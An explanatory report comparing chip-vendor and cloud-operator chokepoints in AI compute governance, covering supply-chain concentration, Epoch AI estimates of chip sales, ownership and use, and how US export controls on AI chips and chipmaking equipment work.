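# Chip-vendor chokepoints versus operator chokepoints in compute governance

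## The AI compute supply chain and its two kinds of chokepoint

Compute governance means steering the development or use of artificial intelligence (AI) through rules on the computing power, or compute, that it needs. Developers train and run the largest AI models on thousands of specialised chips working together. A small group of firms design and manufacture those chips, and another small group own most of the data centres that house them. Both stages are chokepoints, because most AI compute must pass through them and few firms control them. A government that wants to influence advanced AI can therefore regulate the chip vendors or the operators, meaning the cloud companies that run large computing capacity and the AI developers that use it.

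The United States has tried both kinds of chokepoint. In October 2022 it barred vendors from selling the most capable AI chips to Chinese organisations. A year later President Biden ordered the Commerce Department to draft rules requiring American cloud operators to report foreign customers who train very large models. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. The usefulness of a chokepoint depends on how much compute it covers, what a government can learn or stop through it, and which state can use it.

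### From lithography machine to trained model

The supply chain for Nvidia's Blackwell, one of its main AI processors, begins with ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines. These machines print circuit features smaller than a virus onto silicon, and a single one can weigh 165 tons, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by the research group Epoch AI. Two Japanese firms, Nikon and Canon, also build lithography equipment, but neither has brought an EUV machine to market, according to the OECD's *Competition in artificial intelligence infrastructure*.

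TSMC, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company, uses ASML's machines. It is a foundry, a company that makes chips to other firms' designs, and it produces nearly all leading AI chips. For a Blackwell, it makes the logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the arithmetic. The dies also need to receive data very quickly, and they get it from stacks of high-bandwidth memory. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make most of this memory and ship it to TSMC, which joins memory and logic in one package by a process called CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate).

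None of these inputs can replace another. A foundry with spare capacity cannot finish an AI chip without memory, and Epoch AI judges that memory was perhaps the tightest constraint on output in late 2025. So a state with authority over any one stage can hold up production along the whole chain. Akimitsu (2026) argues in *Artificial Intelligence*, a study of concentration along the chain, that the danger at such a stage is losing the input altogether, because a higher price for it would barely change the cost of the final product. This argument applies better to lithography than to memory, which is the most expensive component of the chip.

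Nvidia designs its chips and the software around them but owns none of these factories. Its annual report, Nvidia (2026), names the firms that do the rest: TSMC and Samsung for silicon wafers, the three memory makers, and contractors such as Hon Hai, Wistron and Fabrinet for assembly and testing. Nvidia's rival AMD, Google and Amazon also design chips and, like Nvidia, depend on TSMC to make them. Google and Amazon design theirs mainly for their own data centres. Google develops its chip, the TPU, with the chip company Broadcom, and Amazon's chip is the Trainium.

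The finished processor often goes to an intermediary before it reaches the company that will run it. Nvidia's direct customers include server manufacturers, system integrators and distributors, which build the chips into servers or pass them on. The chips are harder to trace after this point. For the year to January 2026, Nvidia estimated that 76 per cent of its data-centre revenue from customers headquartered in Taiwan came from end buyers in the United States and Europe. That estimate doesn't show which building holds which chip, though Nvidia may know more than it publishes.

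The finished chips are installed in a data centre, whose owner supplies electricity (about 1,000 watts per chip at full load), cooling, and the fast network that lets thousands of chips work on one task. A developer uses the chips to train a model and then to run it for customers, which is called inference. The developer sometimes owns the data centre but more commonly rents capacity in it.

### Four properties that make compute governable

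*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard account of why this chain interests governments. It compares compute with the other inputs to AI, chiefly data, algorithms and skilled people, and identifies four properties that set compute apart.

- **Detectability.** Large-scale AI needs big, power-hungry buildings. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts before anyone counts the cooling, storage and networking.
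- **Excludability.** Anyone who wants to use a chip must possess it or rent it, and whoever possesses it can shut everyone else out. A published algorithm offers no such control, since anyone can copy it at almost no cost.
- **Quantifiability.** Officials can count chips and compare their operations per second, memory and bandwidth. Nobody has a comparable measure of talent.
- **Supply-chain concentration.** A handful of firms dominate several of the steps that produce AI chips, and entry is slow and expensive.

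An official who finds a data centre still does not know which models its chips are training. Sastry and colleagues point out that for the official to learn this, the owner would have to monitor and report how customers use the machines, and separate AI work from everything else in the building.

As evidence of concentration, they cite ASML, TSMC and Nvidia at one end of the supply chain and the few large providers that lead the cloud computing market at the other. They warn that these facts could change over time, and that governability could change with them. The warning applies most directly to concentration, which depends on the structure of the industry. The other properties depend more on the hardware, since a chip is a countable physical object however many companies sell it. But concentration, in their account, strengthens the other properties. For example, an official can count the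 world's AI chips far more easily if five companies sell them than if fifty do.

### Levers on vendors and levers on operators

Vendor controls apply to a chip once, before or at the moment of sale, while operator controls apply to a service or activity for as long as it continues. *Accessing Controlled AI Chips via Infrastructure-as-a-Service (IaaS)* (Heim and Egan, 2023), a submission to the US Commerce Department, gives the clearest comparison of what a government can control by regulating physical chips and what it can control by regulating compute that customers rent over a network.

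| | Physical chips | Cloud compute |
|---|---|---|
| Country | First destination only; no direct control over resale | Provider can refuse by location or jurisdiction, if it checks its customers |
| User | Buyer at first sale only | Provider can verify customers continuously |
| Use | No control after the sale | Provider knows the volume of use, a clue to the scale of the project |
| Later changes | None after export | Provider can restrict or cut off access at any time |

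A vendor can learn at the point of sale who is ordering chips, how many and of what kind, but it knows less afterwards. CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, noted that neither exporters nor the Commerce Department had a reliable way of knowing who held AI chips after export, and that officials therefore applied the controls regardless of who would use the chips or for what purpose.

Controls on chip vendors can stop only future shipments. In April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell its H20 chip to China. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for surplus stock and purchase commitments, but the rule did not apply to the H20s it had already delivered.

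Each sale happens only once, but buyers return for new chips, so a vendor has more than one chance to refuse them. A refusal has a slow effect as well as an immediate one, because a developer that loses access to new chips can keep using its old ones and fall behind over several years. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between the release of a leading AI chip and the last frontier model that developers trained on it. Withholding lithography machines works more slowly still, since it limits the chips that a country can make years later. The "none" entries in the table describe chips as vendors sold them in 2023. Functions built into the hardware could in principle extend a vendor's control past the sale.

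Cloud providers start with much better information than chip vendors. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) found that a provider could probably use the billing records and basic technical data it already collects to tell a large training run from inference and add up the compute that each consumed. The provider could not learn what data went into the training, or whether the developer had run a particular safety test, without access to the customer's code and data. Each provider also knows only its own part of a customer's total use.

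According to Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, cloud companies generally say that they do not monitor customers' workloads, partly to protect privacy, although they have the technical ability. Much of the appeal of governing compute through operators therefore remains potential until a law, such as a know-your-customer rule, or a contract obliges them to check, keep records and act on them.

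Akimitsu uses two terms from the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. A state with jurisdiction over the hub of an economic network can deny its adversaries access (the chokepoint effect) and gather information from what passes through the hub (the panopticon effect). Vendor levers offer mostly denial, while operator levers offer both, and the two can conflict. Tan observes that Chinese companies' use of American clouds may let US intelligence agencies see their progress, which a ban would prevent.

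The levers also differ in geography. An export rule does not cover a sale to a company operating inside the United States, even one with a foreign parent, so it does not affect the largest American data centres. It also does not necessarily cover a foreign user who never takes delivery of the chips. Tan describes INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that remotely used about 2,300 American-designed Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre, which US law allowed at the time. A vendor lever gives influence over this case to the states along the chip's supply chain, while an operator lever gives it first to Indonesia and to whichever state has authority over the data centre's owner.

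### Owning, renting and using compute

"Operator" covers two roles that often fall to different companies. A cloud provider holds the chips and can switch them off, while a developer decides what they compute. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, mostly rent their chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI described both as almost entirely dependent on the hyperscalers, the largest data centre owners: Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and, in some counts, Oracle. A rule that binds only chip owners would affect OpenAI's training runs indirectly, through its cloud providers, whereas a rule on developers would apply to OpenAI directly, wherever it rents.

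The same compute can be rented more than once. Epoch AI notes that Microsoft acquires some of its capacity from neoclouds, newer and smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips, and rents it on to its own customers. Meta owns a great deal of compute but has also signed cloud deals with Google and the neocloud CoreWeave. SpaceX builds data centres for its own models but now rents some of that capacity to Anthropic and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer*.

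In August 2026, Anthropic agreed to spend $45 billion over six years on capacity in West Virginia from Nscale, a London company (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale*). Britain might claim some authority over Nscale as the owner of that compute, but the site and the developer using it are both American.

It can also be unclear which company is using a chip. Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell access to OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through their own cloud services. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* points out that the developer earns money from the chips running its models but may have no operational control over them, and so may be unable to move them to research. Including these chips can substantially change a count of the developer's compute.

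The distinction between vendor and operator fits Google least well, because Google designs TPUs, installs them in its own data centres, trains its Gemini models on them and rents capacity to outside customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* divides Google's compute among DeepMind, other internal work and cloud customers. When Google installs a TPU in its own data centre, a government has no outside sale to block, although pressure on TSMC could still stop the chip from being made. Google also has no outside customer to identify when it trains its own model there. Heim and colleagues count firms that supply compute only to themselves as compute providers, so that a company cannot escape a duty by calling its use internal.

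### Two ways the chain could change

Either end of the chain could become less concentrated while the other stays as it is. Suppose first that chip supply diversifies and a few operators keep most of the compute. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) cautions that diversification has to be judged stage by stage, because a second designer adds little if it shares a foundry, packaging line or memory supplier with the first. A customer who moves from Nvidia to AMD, for example, changes designers but still depends on TSMC. Huawei's AI chips, by contrast, come from a separate manufacturing chain, which it built up after American export controls restricted its access to TSMC.

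Now suppose chip supply stays concentrated while the number of operators grows. Neoclouds expand, governments pay for national facilities, and developers buy their own chips, as Anthropic planned to do with TPUs in 2026. A regulator would have to deal with many more data centre owners, in more countries, but their chips would still come from the same few suppliers. In each case, would the remaining chokepoint give a government the same reach over compute and the same knowledge of what people do with it, and would it be the same government?

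## How concentrated chip supply and compute ownership are

A rule on chip vendors or operators covers only the compute that passes through the firms it binds. Market shares show how much that is, and the simplest summary of them is the largest firm's share. It shows whether one company could disrupt most of a market alone, but not how the rest of the market is divided, since a leader with 40 per cent might have two rivals or sixty.

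The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) takes in every firm. It is the sum of the squared percentage shares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

On the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a monopoly scores 10,000 and ten equal firms score 1,000. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, so an HHI of 2,500 corresponds to four firms. American competition authorities use the index to review mergers. In 2023 they lowered the threshold for a highly concentrated market from 2,500 to 1,800. Akimitsu also uses the 1,800 threshold to compare the layers of the AI supply chain.

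Squaring market shares gives large firms most of the weight. This suits merger review, where the concern is one firm's power over prices. A compute regulator instead needs to know a rule's coverage, meaning how much of the relevant compute it would reach, and how few firms the regulator would have to supervise to achieve that coverage.

Suppose one company owns 70 per cent of all AI chips and thousands of small owners hold the rest. The HHI is about 4,900. If the company splits into five equal parts, the HHI drops to about 980, far below the merger threshold, but a rule that binds the five parts still covers 70 per cent of the chips. An agency can supervise five firms, though it takes more work than supervising one, and any of them may comply slowly.

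### Lithography, packaging, fabrication and memory

The manufacturing layers are the most concentrated part of the chain. These figures describe the market in 2025.

| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography | ASML, 100% | 10,000 | Akimitsu |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 | Akimitsu |
| Fabrication at 5 nanometres and below | TSMC, about 90% | 8,100 or more | Share from Epoch AI |
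| High-bandwidth memory | Largest of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 | Akimitsu |
| Chip-design software | Top three firms, 74% | 2,030 | Akimitsu |

Akimitsu squares only the shares of firms that the source names, so each score is a minimum. This makes little difference in packaging, where TSMC's 90 per cent share contributes 8,100 points and a single rival with the other 10 per cent would add only 100. The memory score implies that the two smaller suppliers each hold a little over a fifth of the market. A regulator would therefore need two memory makers to cover most of the memory layer, but only one company for lithography, packaging or fabrication.

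Akimitsu reports that 92 per cent of leading-edge logic chips are fabricated in Taiwan. This is the territory's share, which matters for working out which state can use the chokepoint. Epoch AI puts the share of one company, TSMC, at 85 to 95 per cent.

Production has grown rapidly without spreading to more firms. TSMC's capacity for CoWoS, the packaging that virtually all high-end AI chips need, rose from between 13,000 and 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 to between 65,000 and 75,000 two years later. Industry reports put it at 90,000 to 110,000 by the end of 2026. The market for high-bandwidth memory roughly doubled in value between 2024 and 2025, to about $35 billion, and the same three firms supplied it.

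### Why estimates of Nvidia's share differ

Published figures for chip design vary much more. Akimitsu, using analysts' estimates for 2025, reports that one firm supplies about 86 per cent of AI accelerators. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's chips account for 65 per cent of the computing power of AI chips sold from 2022 through 2025, and Google's for 18 per cent.

Chip companies rarely publish how many AI chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales from revenue. It takes Nvidia's quarterly revenue from AI computing products, splits it among chip models using the company's comments to investors, and divides each part by a range of likely prices. Nvidia had $102.3 billion of this revenue in the year to January 2025, and Epoch AI assumes that its H100 and H200 chips sold for $25,000 to $32,000 in 2024. For Google's TPUs, Epoch AI starts from Broadcom's revenue and estimates a price from production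 costs and Broadcom's profit margin. Amazon has disclosed some Trainium2 volumes, and the figures for Huawei come from outside analysts.

Because the inputs are ranges, Epoch AI runs most of these models many times, drawing different values from the ranges each time (a Monte Carlo simulation). It reports the median result, with the 5th to 95th percentiles as the uncertainty range. One outside check comes from Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, who said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, not counting China. The model's estimates were 4.3 million and 2.54 million.

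The estimates for other companies are less certain. In January 2026 Epoch AI raised its estimate of the computing capacity of TPUs by 36 per cent, because experts said Google had moved to newer chips faster than Epoch had assumed. In March it cut its count of Trainium2 chips from about 2.5 million to 1.4 million.

Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into H100-equivalents (H100e). It divides a chip's peak rate of 8-bit operations by that of an Nvidia H100, so a seventh-generation TPU counts as about 2.3 H100e. As Epoch AI notes, this works best for training, where arithmetic is usually the bottleneck. It works less well for inference, which depends more on memory. Li estimated in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6 times.

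The choice of unit probably explains most of the gap between 65 and 86 per cent. Epoch AI's January 2026 table lists the number, computing power and estimated cost of the chips each company supplied in every quarter. For the third quarter of 2025, those figures give four different shares for Nvidia.

| Measure | Nvidia's share, third quarter of 2025 |
|---|---|
| Number of chips | 38% |
| Computing power (H100e) | 61% |
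| Estimated cost | 77% |
| Estimated cost, without Google's and Amazon's chips | 87% |

Nvidia's chips are more powerful than most, so its share of computing power exceeds its share of chips. They also cost more per unit of computing power. A Blackwell B300 cost roughly $17,000 per H100e, against about $5,000 for a seventh-generation TPU. Excluding Google's and Amazon's in-house chips gives a result very close to Akimitsu's 86 per cent. The later cut to the Trainium2 count would raise the first three shares by a few points and leave the last unchanged.

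The figure a regulator should use depends on the rule. Measuring by computing power better shows how much AI compute a rule on Nvidia would miss, because it includes Google's in-house TPUs. For a rule that applies only to sales between companies, the 87 per cent figure is more accurate.

### Has Nvidia's share fallen?

In Epoch AI's data, Nvidia's share of cumulative computing power falls from 100 per cent in early 2022 to 65 per cent at the end of 2025, but the starting figure is an artefact because the early 2022 data include only Nvidia's chips. The ownership figures include Google's chips only from 2023, and sales data for Amazon, AMD and Huawei begin in 2024.

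New sales give a fairer picture once the data covers all five companies. In the January 2026 table, Nvidia's share of the computing power sold was 62 per cent in the first quarter of 2024 and 61 per cent in the third quarter of 2025. Its share of the combined Nvidia and Google total fell from 83 to 75 per cent over that period, but its overall share stayed almost level because the combined sales of Amazon, AMD and Huawei grew more slowly than the market.

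Google's supply then jumped in 2026. In *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents*, Josh You estimated that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter, 65 per cent more than in the second. The mix also shifted to more powerful chips, so the computing power shipped doubled to 2 million H100e.

The quarter's large TPU shipments don't show that Google is overtaking other chip vendors. The computing power of all AI chips sold per quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, according to Josh You in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*. TPU shipments also grew about 2.5 times over the year, from about 0.8 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025. If the whole market kept to its average pace, TPUs still made up about a fifth of new computing power, as they had a year earlier.

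The HHI for chip design at the end of 2025 was probably near 4,600, equivalent to a market with slightly more than two equal firms. Nvidia's 65 per cent share contributes 4,225 points and Google's 18 per cent contributes 324. Other designers, chiefly Amazon, AMD and Huawei, hold the remaining 17 per cent. The total would be 4,549 if that remainder were split among countless tiny firms and 4,838 if one firm held it all. With Akimitsu's 86 per cent, the HHI would be at least 7,396. Chip design is highly concentrated on either measure, though less so than packaging or lithography.

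### Who owns the chips

Ownership is harder to estimate than sales, because vendors seldom name their customers. Nvidia has told investors several times that its four or five largest customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that half among the hyperscalers using analysts' reports and the companies' capital spending. For most of 2025, it attributes about 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to Microsoft, 13 per cent to Meta, and 9 per cent each to Amazon and Google, with a smaller and less certain share for Oracle. It assigns every TPU to Google, every Trainium to Amazon and every Huawei chip to China.

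Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Another summary of the same dataset put their share at about two-thirds, up from roughly 60 per cent. The level is therefore uncertain by several points, but both summaries show a rise. The hyperscalers' share of all compute is well above their share of Nvidia's sales, partly because Google and Amazon also own chips they designed themselves. Google held around 5 million H100 equivalents, a quarter of the world total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Almost 4 million of that came from TPUs (range 3.1 to 4.5 million).

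Epoch AI estimates that, among the other owners, Microsoft has just under 3.5 million H100e, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25 million and Oracle just over 1 million. The five companies' shares of the roughly 20 million H100e sold are about 25, 17, 13, 11 and 5 per cent, and the squares of those shares add up to 1,229. If no other owner is larger than Oracle, the rest add at most 145 points, so the HHI for ownership is between about 1,230 and 1,375, the same as in a market of seven or eight equal firms.

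Akimitsu calculates a similar figure, 1,410, for cloud companies from their revenue shares and calls it a proxy for installed computing capacity. The revenue figure excludes Meta, which has no cloud business, and includes cloud services unrelated to AI.

By the standards of merger review, chip design is highly concentrated and compute ownership is not. The difference looks much smaller to a regulator that wants to cover most of the world's AI compute by supervising a few companies. Two designers account for 83 per cent of that compute and five owners hold 71 per cent of it, and an agency that can supervise two companies can probably supervise five.

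The remaining 29 per cent would be harder to reach. Chinese companies own just over 5 per cent of the world total, not counting smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad. SpaceX, neoclouds and many other owners hold the rest, and Epoch AI has no full breakdown.

A rule that applied to five companies would cover most of the world's deployed AI compute, including their many smaller sites, whereas inspecting every very large data centre would cover only about a quarter of it. *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026) reported that Epoch AI had identified more than 60 such centres, in operation or under construction, as of July 2026. Their combined capacity was about 12 million H100e, or 27 per cent of the world's deployed AI compute.

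Compute is more concentrated by country than by company. All five hyperscalers are American, and the United States has received 72 per cent of global compute since 2022, compared with about 10 per cent for China (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). The hyperscalers' 71 per cent share covers a different set of chips from the 72 per cent, since hyperscalers also build abroad and other companies own chips in the United States. On either measure, the US government has a claim to authority over most of the world's AI compute.

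Akimitsu finds the same pattern among the organisations that release frontier models. The HHI by organisation was around 490 in 2025, while the HHI by country was 5,539 in the first seven months of 2026 because nearly all of the organisations are in the United States or China.

### Who uses the compute

Ownership data do not show which developers train models on rented chips. Epoch AI has estimated the compute that five American developers used in December 2025 for research, training and inference.

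| Developer | Median estimate (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The estimate for OpenAI is based on the company's disclosure that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of capacity. The ranges for Google DeepMind and Meta are wide because Epoch AI is unsure how much of their parent companies' compute they receive.

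The median estimates for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100e. Their share of the world's compute depends on how long chips take to start running after they are sold, which may be weeks or months. Vendors had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025. About 16 million of those were running if installation takes one quarter, and about 12 million if it takes two. The five developers' total is 31 per cent of the compute sold, 38 per cent of the compute running if there is a one-quarter delay, and 51 per cent if there is a two-quarter delay. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five probably used less than half of the world's compute and that OpenAI alone used 10 to 15 per cent.

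Compute use is therefore the least concentrated layer. With 16 million H100-equivalents (H100e) in operation, the five developers contribute only about 330 points to a Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI). Much of the remaining compute probably goes to smaller language-model companies, openly released models that anyone can run, and the recommender systems that choose posts and ads on social media.

A regulator concerned only with the most advanced models has no reason to regulate recommender systems and can exclude their compute from the calculation. Five developers would then account for a much larger share of the remaining compute, but not all of it, since Epoch AI (2026) has so far covered only American developers and lists the leading Chinese laboratories among the other frontier developers.

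This layer may also become more concentrated. OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 15 to 20 per cent of the compute in operation at the end of 2025, and both were growing faster than the industry. In a deliberately simple projection, Epoch AI starts the two companies at 20 per cent and assumes their compute grows a third faster than the world's. Their share then reaches 40 per cent in two and a half years and about 80 per cent in five. Growth would have to slow before then unless chip production sped up a great deal, so the projection is better evidence that their share will rise than of when it will reach those levels.

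Adding shares of use to shares of ownership would double-count chips, because the chips OpenAI uses are already in the totals for Microsoft, Oracle and other cloud providers.

### Combining vendor rules and operator rules

A government can bind vendors and operators at the same time, and many chips will then fall under both rules. As a simple illustration, let V be the share of compute that vendor rules cover and O the share that operator rules cover. Assume that the two are independent, so that a chip from a bound vendor is no more and no less likely than any other chip to belong to a bound operator. The share that escapes both rules is (1 − V)(1 − O), and the share that at least one rule covers is:

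1 − (1 − V)(1 − O)

A vendor rule on Nvidia (V = 65 per cent) and an operator rule on the five hyperscalers (O = 71 per cent) together give 1 − 0.35 × 0.29, or about 90 per cent.

The independence assumption fails when one company is both vendor and operator. Google, for example, designed 18 per cent of the world's compute and owned 25 per cent. Epoch AI's ownership data for 2025 count every TPU as Google's property, so the 18 per cent lies entirely within the 25 per cent. If both rules bound only Google, together they would cover 25 per cent, the same as the operator rule alone, whereas the formula gives 38.5 per cent.

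The same overlap can make the formula's answer too low. A vendor rule on Nvidia doesn't cover TPUs or Trainium chips, but an operator rule on the hyperscalers covers them all, because Google and Amazon own them. The chips outside both rules are mainly Huawei's, along with AMD chips outside the largest fleets, so true coverage is somewhat above 90 per cent. If the government added Google to the vendor rule, V would rise to 83 per cent and the formula's answer to 95 per cent, but actual coverage would not change. Whatever the overlap, joint coverage is at least the larger of V and O and at most their sum.

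Google's roles as chip vendor and compute operator have begun to separate. It started delivering TPU systems to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026 and expects most of the revenue from these agreements in 2027, according to Constellation Research's *Google Cloud starts shipping TPU systems, becomes chipmaker*. In October, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, and Oracle became the first other major cloud company to offer them, Parekh (2026) reported in *AI*. Once other companies own TPUs, a rule on Google as a vendor will cover chips that a rule on Google as an operator does not.

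The formula also leaves out time. A new sales rule does not cover chips already sold, so the share of all compute it covers depends on how fast the stock grows. The world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025, so about two-thirds of the stock at the end of that year was less than a year old. At that pace, a sales rule on a vendor with a steady 65 per cent of the market would cover about 43 per cent of all AI compute after one year.

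## Export controls on chips and chipmaking

Export controls are the main tool governments use today to regulate compute through chip vendors. They require a seller to get a government licence before shipping certain goods to certain countries or buyers. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes the rules for AI chips and decides on licences. Before filling a foreign order, a seller must classify the chip and check where it is going and who will use it. The seller can then ship the chip if no licence is needed, apply for a licence if one is, or turn the order down.

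### Classifying the chip

The seller begins with the chip's total processing performance (TPP), which combines the chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. The formula counts each of these as two operations, a multiplication followed by an addition. Manufacturers count the same way when they advertise a chip's speed, so a seller can multiply the advertised trillions of operations per second by the bit length.

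Nvidia rates the most powerful version of its H100 at about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The chip runs half as fast with 16-bit numbers, but they are twice as long, so the TPP stays the same. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high for calculations in which the chip skips zeros, but the rule uses the ordinary speed.

A second measure, performance density, divides TPP by the area of the chip's logic dies in square millimetres. The H100's die measures 814 square millimetres, so its density is about 19.4. This measure catches small, efficient chips that a buyer could combine to match a large one.

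In October 2023, BIS rewrote 3A090, its control-list entry for AI chips, as two simplified paragraphs in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The entry covers a chip that meets both conditions in any row of this table.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a (stricter) | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a (stricter) | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
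| 3A090.b | 2,400 to just under 4,800 | 1.6 to just under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to just under 5.92 |

The H100 has more than three times the TPP needed for the stricter paragraph.

### Chips designed to fall below the thresholds

Nvidia has designed chips for China to stay within the limits set by the export controls. The first controls, in October 2022, covered only chips that were both fast and able to exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's H800 did arithmetic as fast as the H100 but had a slower link, so Nvidia could sell it to China without a licence. BIS later judged that such chips offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability", according to *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, a study by the think tank CSIS. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800s. The 2023 rule dropped the link-speed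 test, which brought the H800 under control.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, performs 296 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Its TPP is 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold, and its density is about 2.9, below the 3.2 that would have restricted it despite its lower TPP. The H20 has 15 per cent of an H100's TPP, but it moves data to and from memory faster, which makes it more useful for inference than one would expect from its TPP. The licence requirement of April 2025 extended the controls to the H20.

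Chip designers can keep their products just under a published threshold, and regulators may learn only after the chips are on sale that they measured the wrong thing. Anyone can calculate total processing performance (TPP) from a specification sheet, but it is a poor guide to a chip whose main strength is memory or networking.

### Checking the buyer and applying for a licence

An exporter can need a licence to sell a chip to one customer but not to another. CSIS distinguishes controls on listed goods, such as the H100, from controls on particular users and uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) names restricted users on its Entity List. It also restricts certain uses, including advanced chip production in China and, since its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), supercomputers there. BIS can also send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires a licence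 for shipments to a specific customer without any public listing.

Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's licensing rules, an applicant must attach a purchase order and state the total TPP of each item. An order for 1,000 H100s would have a total TPP of about 15.8 million. If the bureau approves the application, it generally licenses no more than the quantity on the purchase order. The bureau can therefore use the paperwork to count the compute each licensed buyer will receive, at least on delivery.

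Sales that need no licence produce far less paperwork. Until November 2026 a vendor could generally sell advanced chips to a company in Singapore or Malaysia without a licence, provided the company had no parent in China or another restricted country and the vendor knew of no forbidden use. The vendor had to check these conditions itself. That month BIS introduced licence requirements for Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, citing the risk of diversion, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Buyers with American headquarters or an American parent can qualify for an exclusion, and the exporter must then report the transaction.

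### Reaching factories outside the United States

The foreign direct product rule extends American export controls to chips that never enter the United States. For example, it can cover an Nvidia chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and sends to a server manufacturer there, which then ships the finished server to Malaysia. The rule applies to foreign-made goods that are the direct product of American technology or software, or that are made in a factory whose equipment is itself such a product. Leading foundries depend on American tools, so the rule covers nearly any advanced chip, including one that a Chinese company designs and orders from TSMC. According to Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 rule kept the worldwide scope of this provision for advanced computing.

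A foundry still has to work out which orders the rule covers, but it may not know who will buy a customer's chip or what product it will go into. BIS therefore issued a rule in January 2025 that put the burden of proof on manufacturers, and corrected it the next month (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, 2025). If BIS has not approved or authorised the designer, the foundry must presume that an advanced logic chip belongs in the stricter paragraph and is meant for data centres.

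The manufacturer can rebut the presumption with evidence. Under the 2025 rule, for example, a trusted packaging company could attest that the finished chip had fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion). The November 2026 rule narrowed the options for rebuttal, depending on where the designer or its parent is headquartered. TSMC now screens chip designers, while Nvidia screens the buyers of finished chips.

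Other controls limit China's ability to make its own AI chips. The Netherlands introduced licence requirements for previously uncontrolled chipmaking equipment in June 2023, and Japan did the same for 23 types of equipment that year. The United States requires a licence for American citizens and companies to support advanced chip production in China, whatever the origin of the goods. In December 2024 it also restricted high-bandwidth memory.

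The same package extended the foreign direct product rule to certain foreign chipmaking equipment containing any American-origin chip. According to CSIS, that definition included chips made with American machines, which covers effectively every chip. On paper, this gives the United States jurisdiction over machines built almost anywhere. But BIS exempted the Netherlands and Japan, which have their own controls, so the Dutch government still largely decides whether an ASML machine can be exported.

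| Control | Firms it depends on most | State with the most direct authority | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales of finished chips | Nvidia | United States | Comparable chips from designers outside American control |
| Fabrication for unapproved designers | TSMC | Taiwan, with the United States acting through the foreign direct product rule | Another advanced foundry that does not depend on American tools |
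| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron | South Korea and the United States | A new supplier able to produce at scale |
| EUV lithography | ASML | Netherlands | A rival machine, or a change in Dutch policy |

Controls on chips and controls on chipmaking can fail at different times. If AMD took half of Nvidia's market, the United States would have to supervise another seller but would keep its authority over chip sales. If a Chinese foundry learned to make competitive chips in volume, a ban on Nvidia's chips would matter less to Chinese developers, but restrictions on lithography and memory could still limit how many chips the foundry made.

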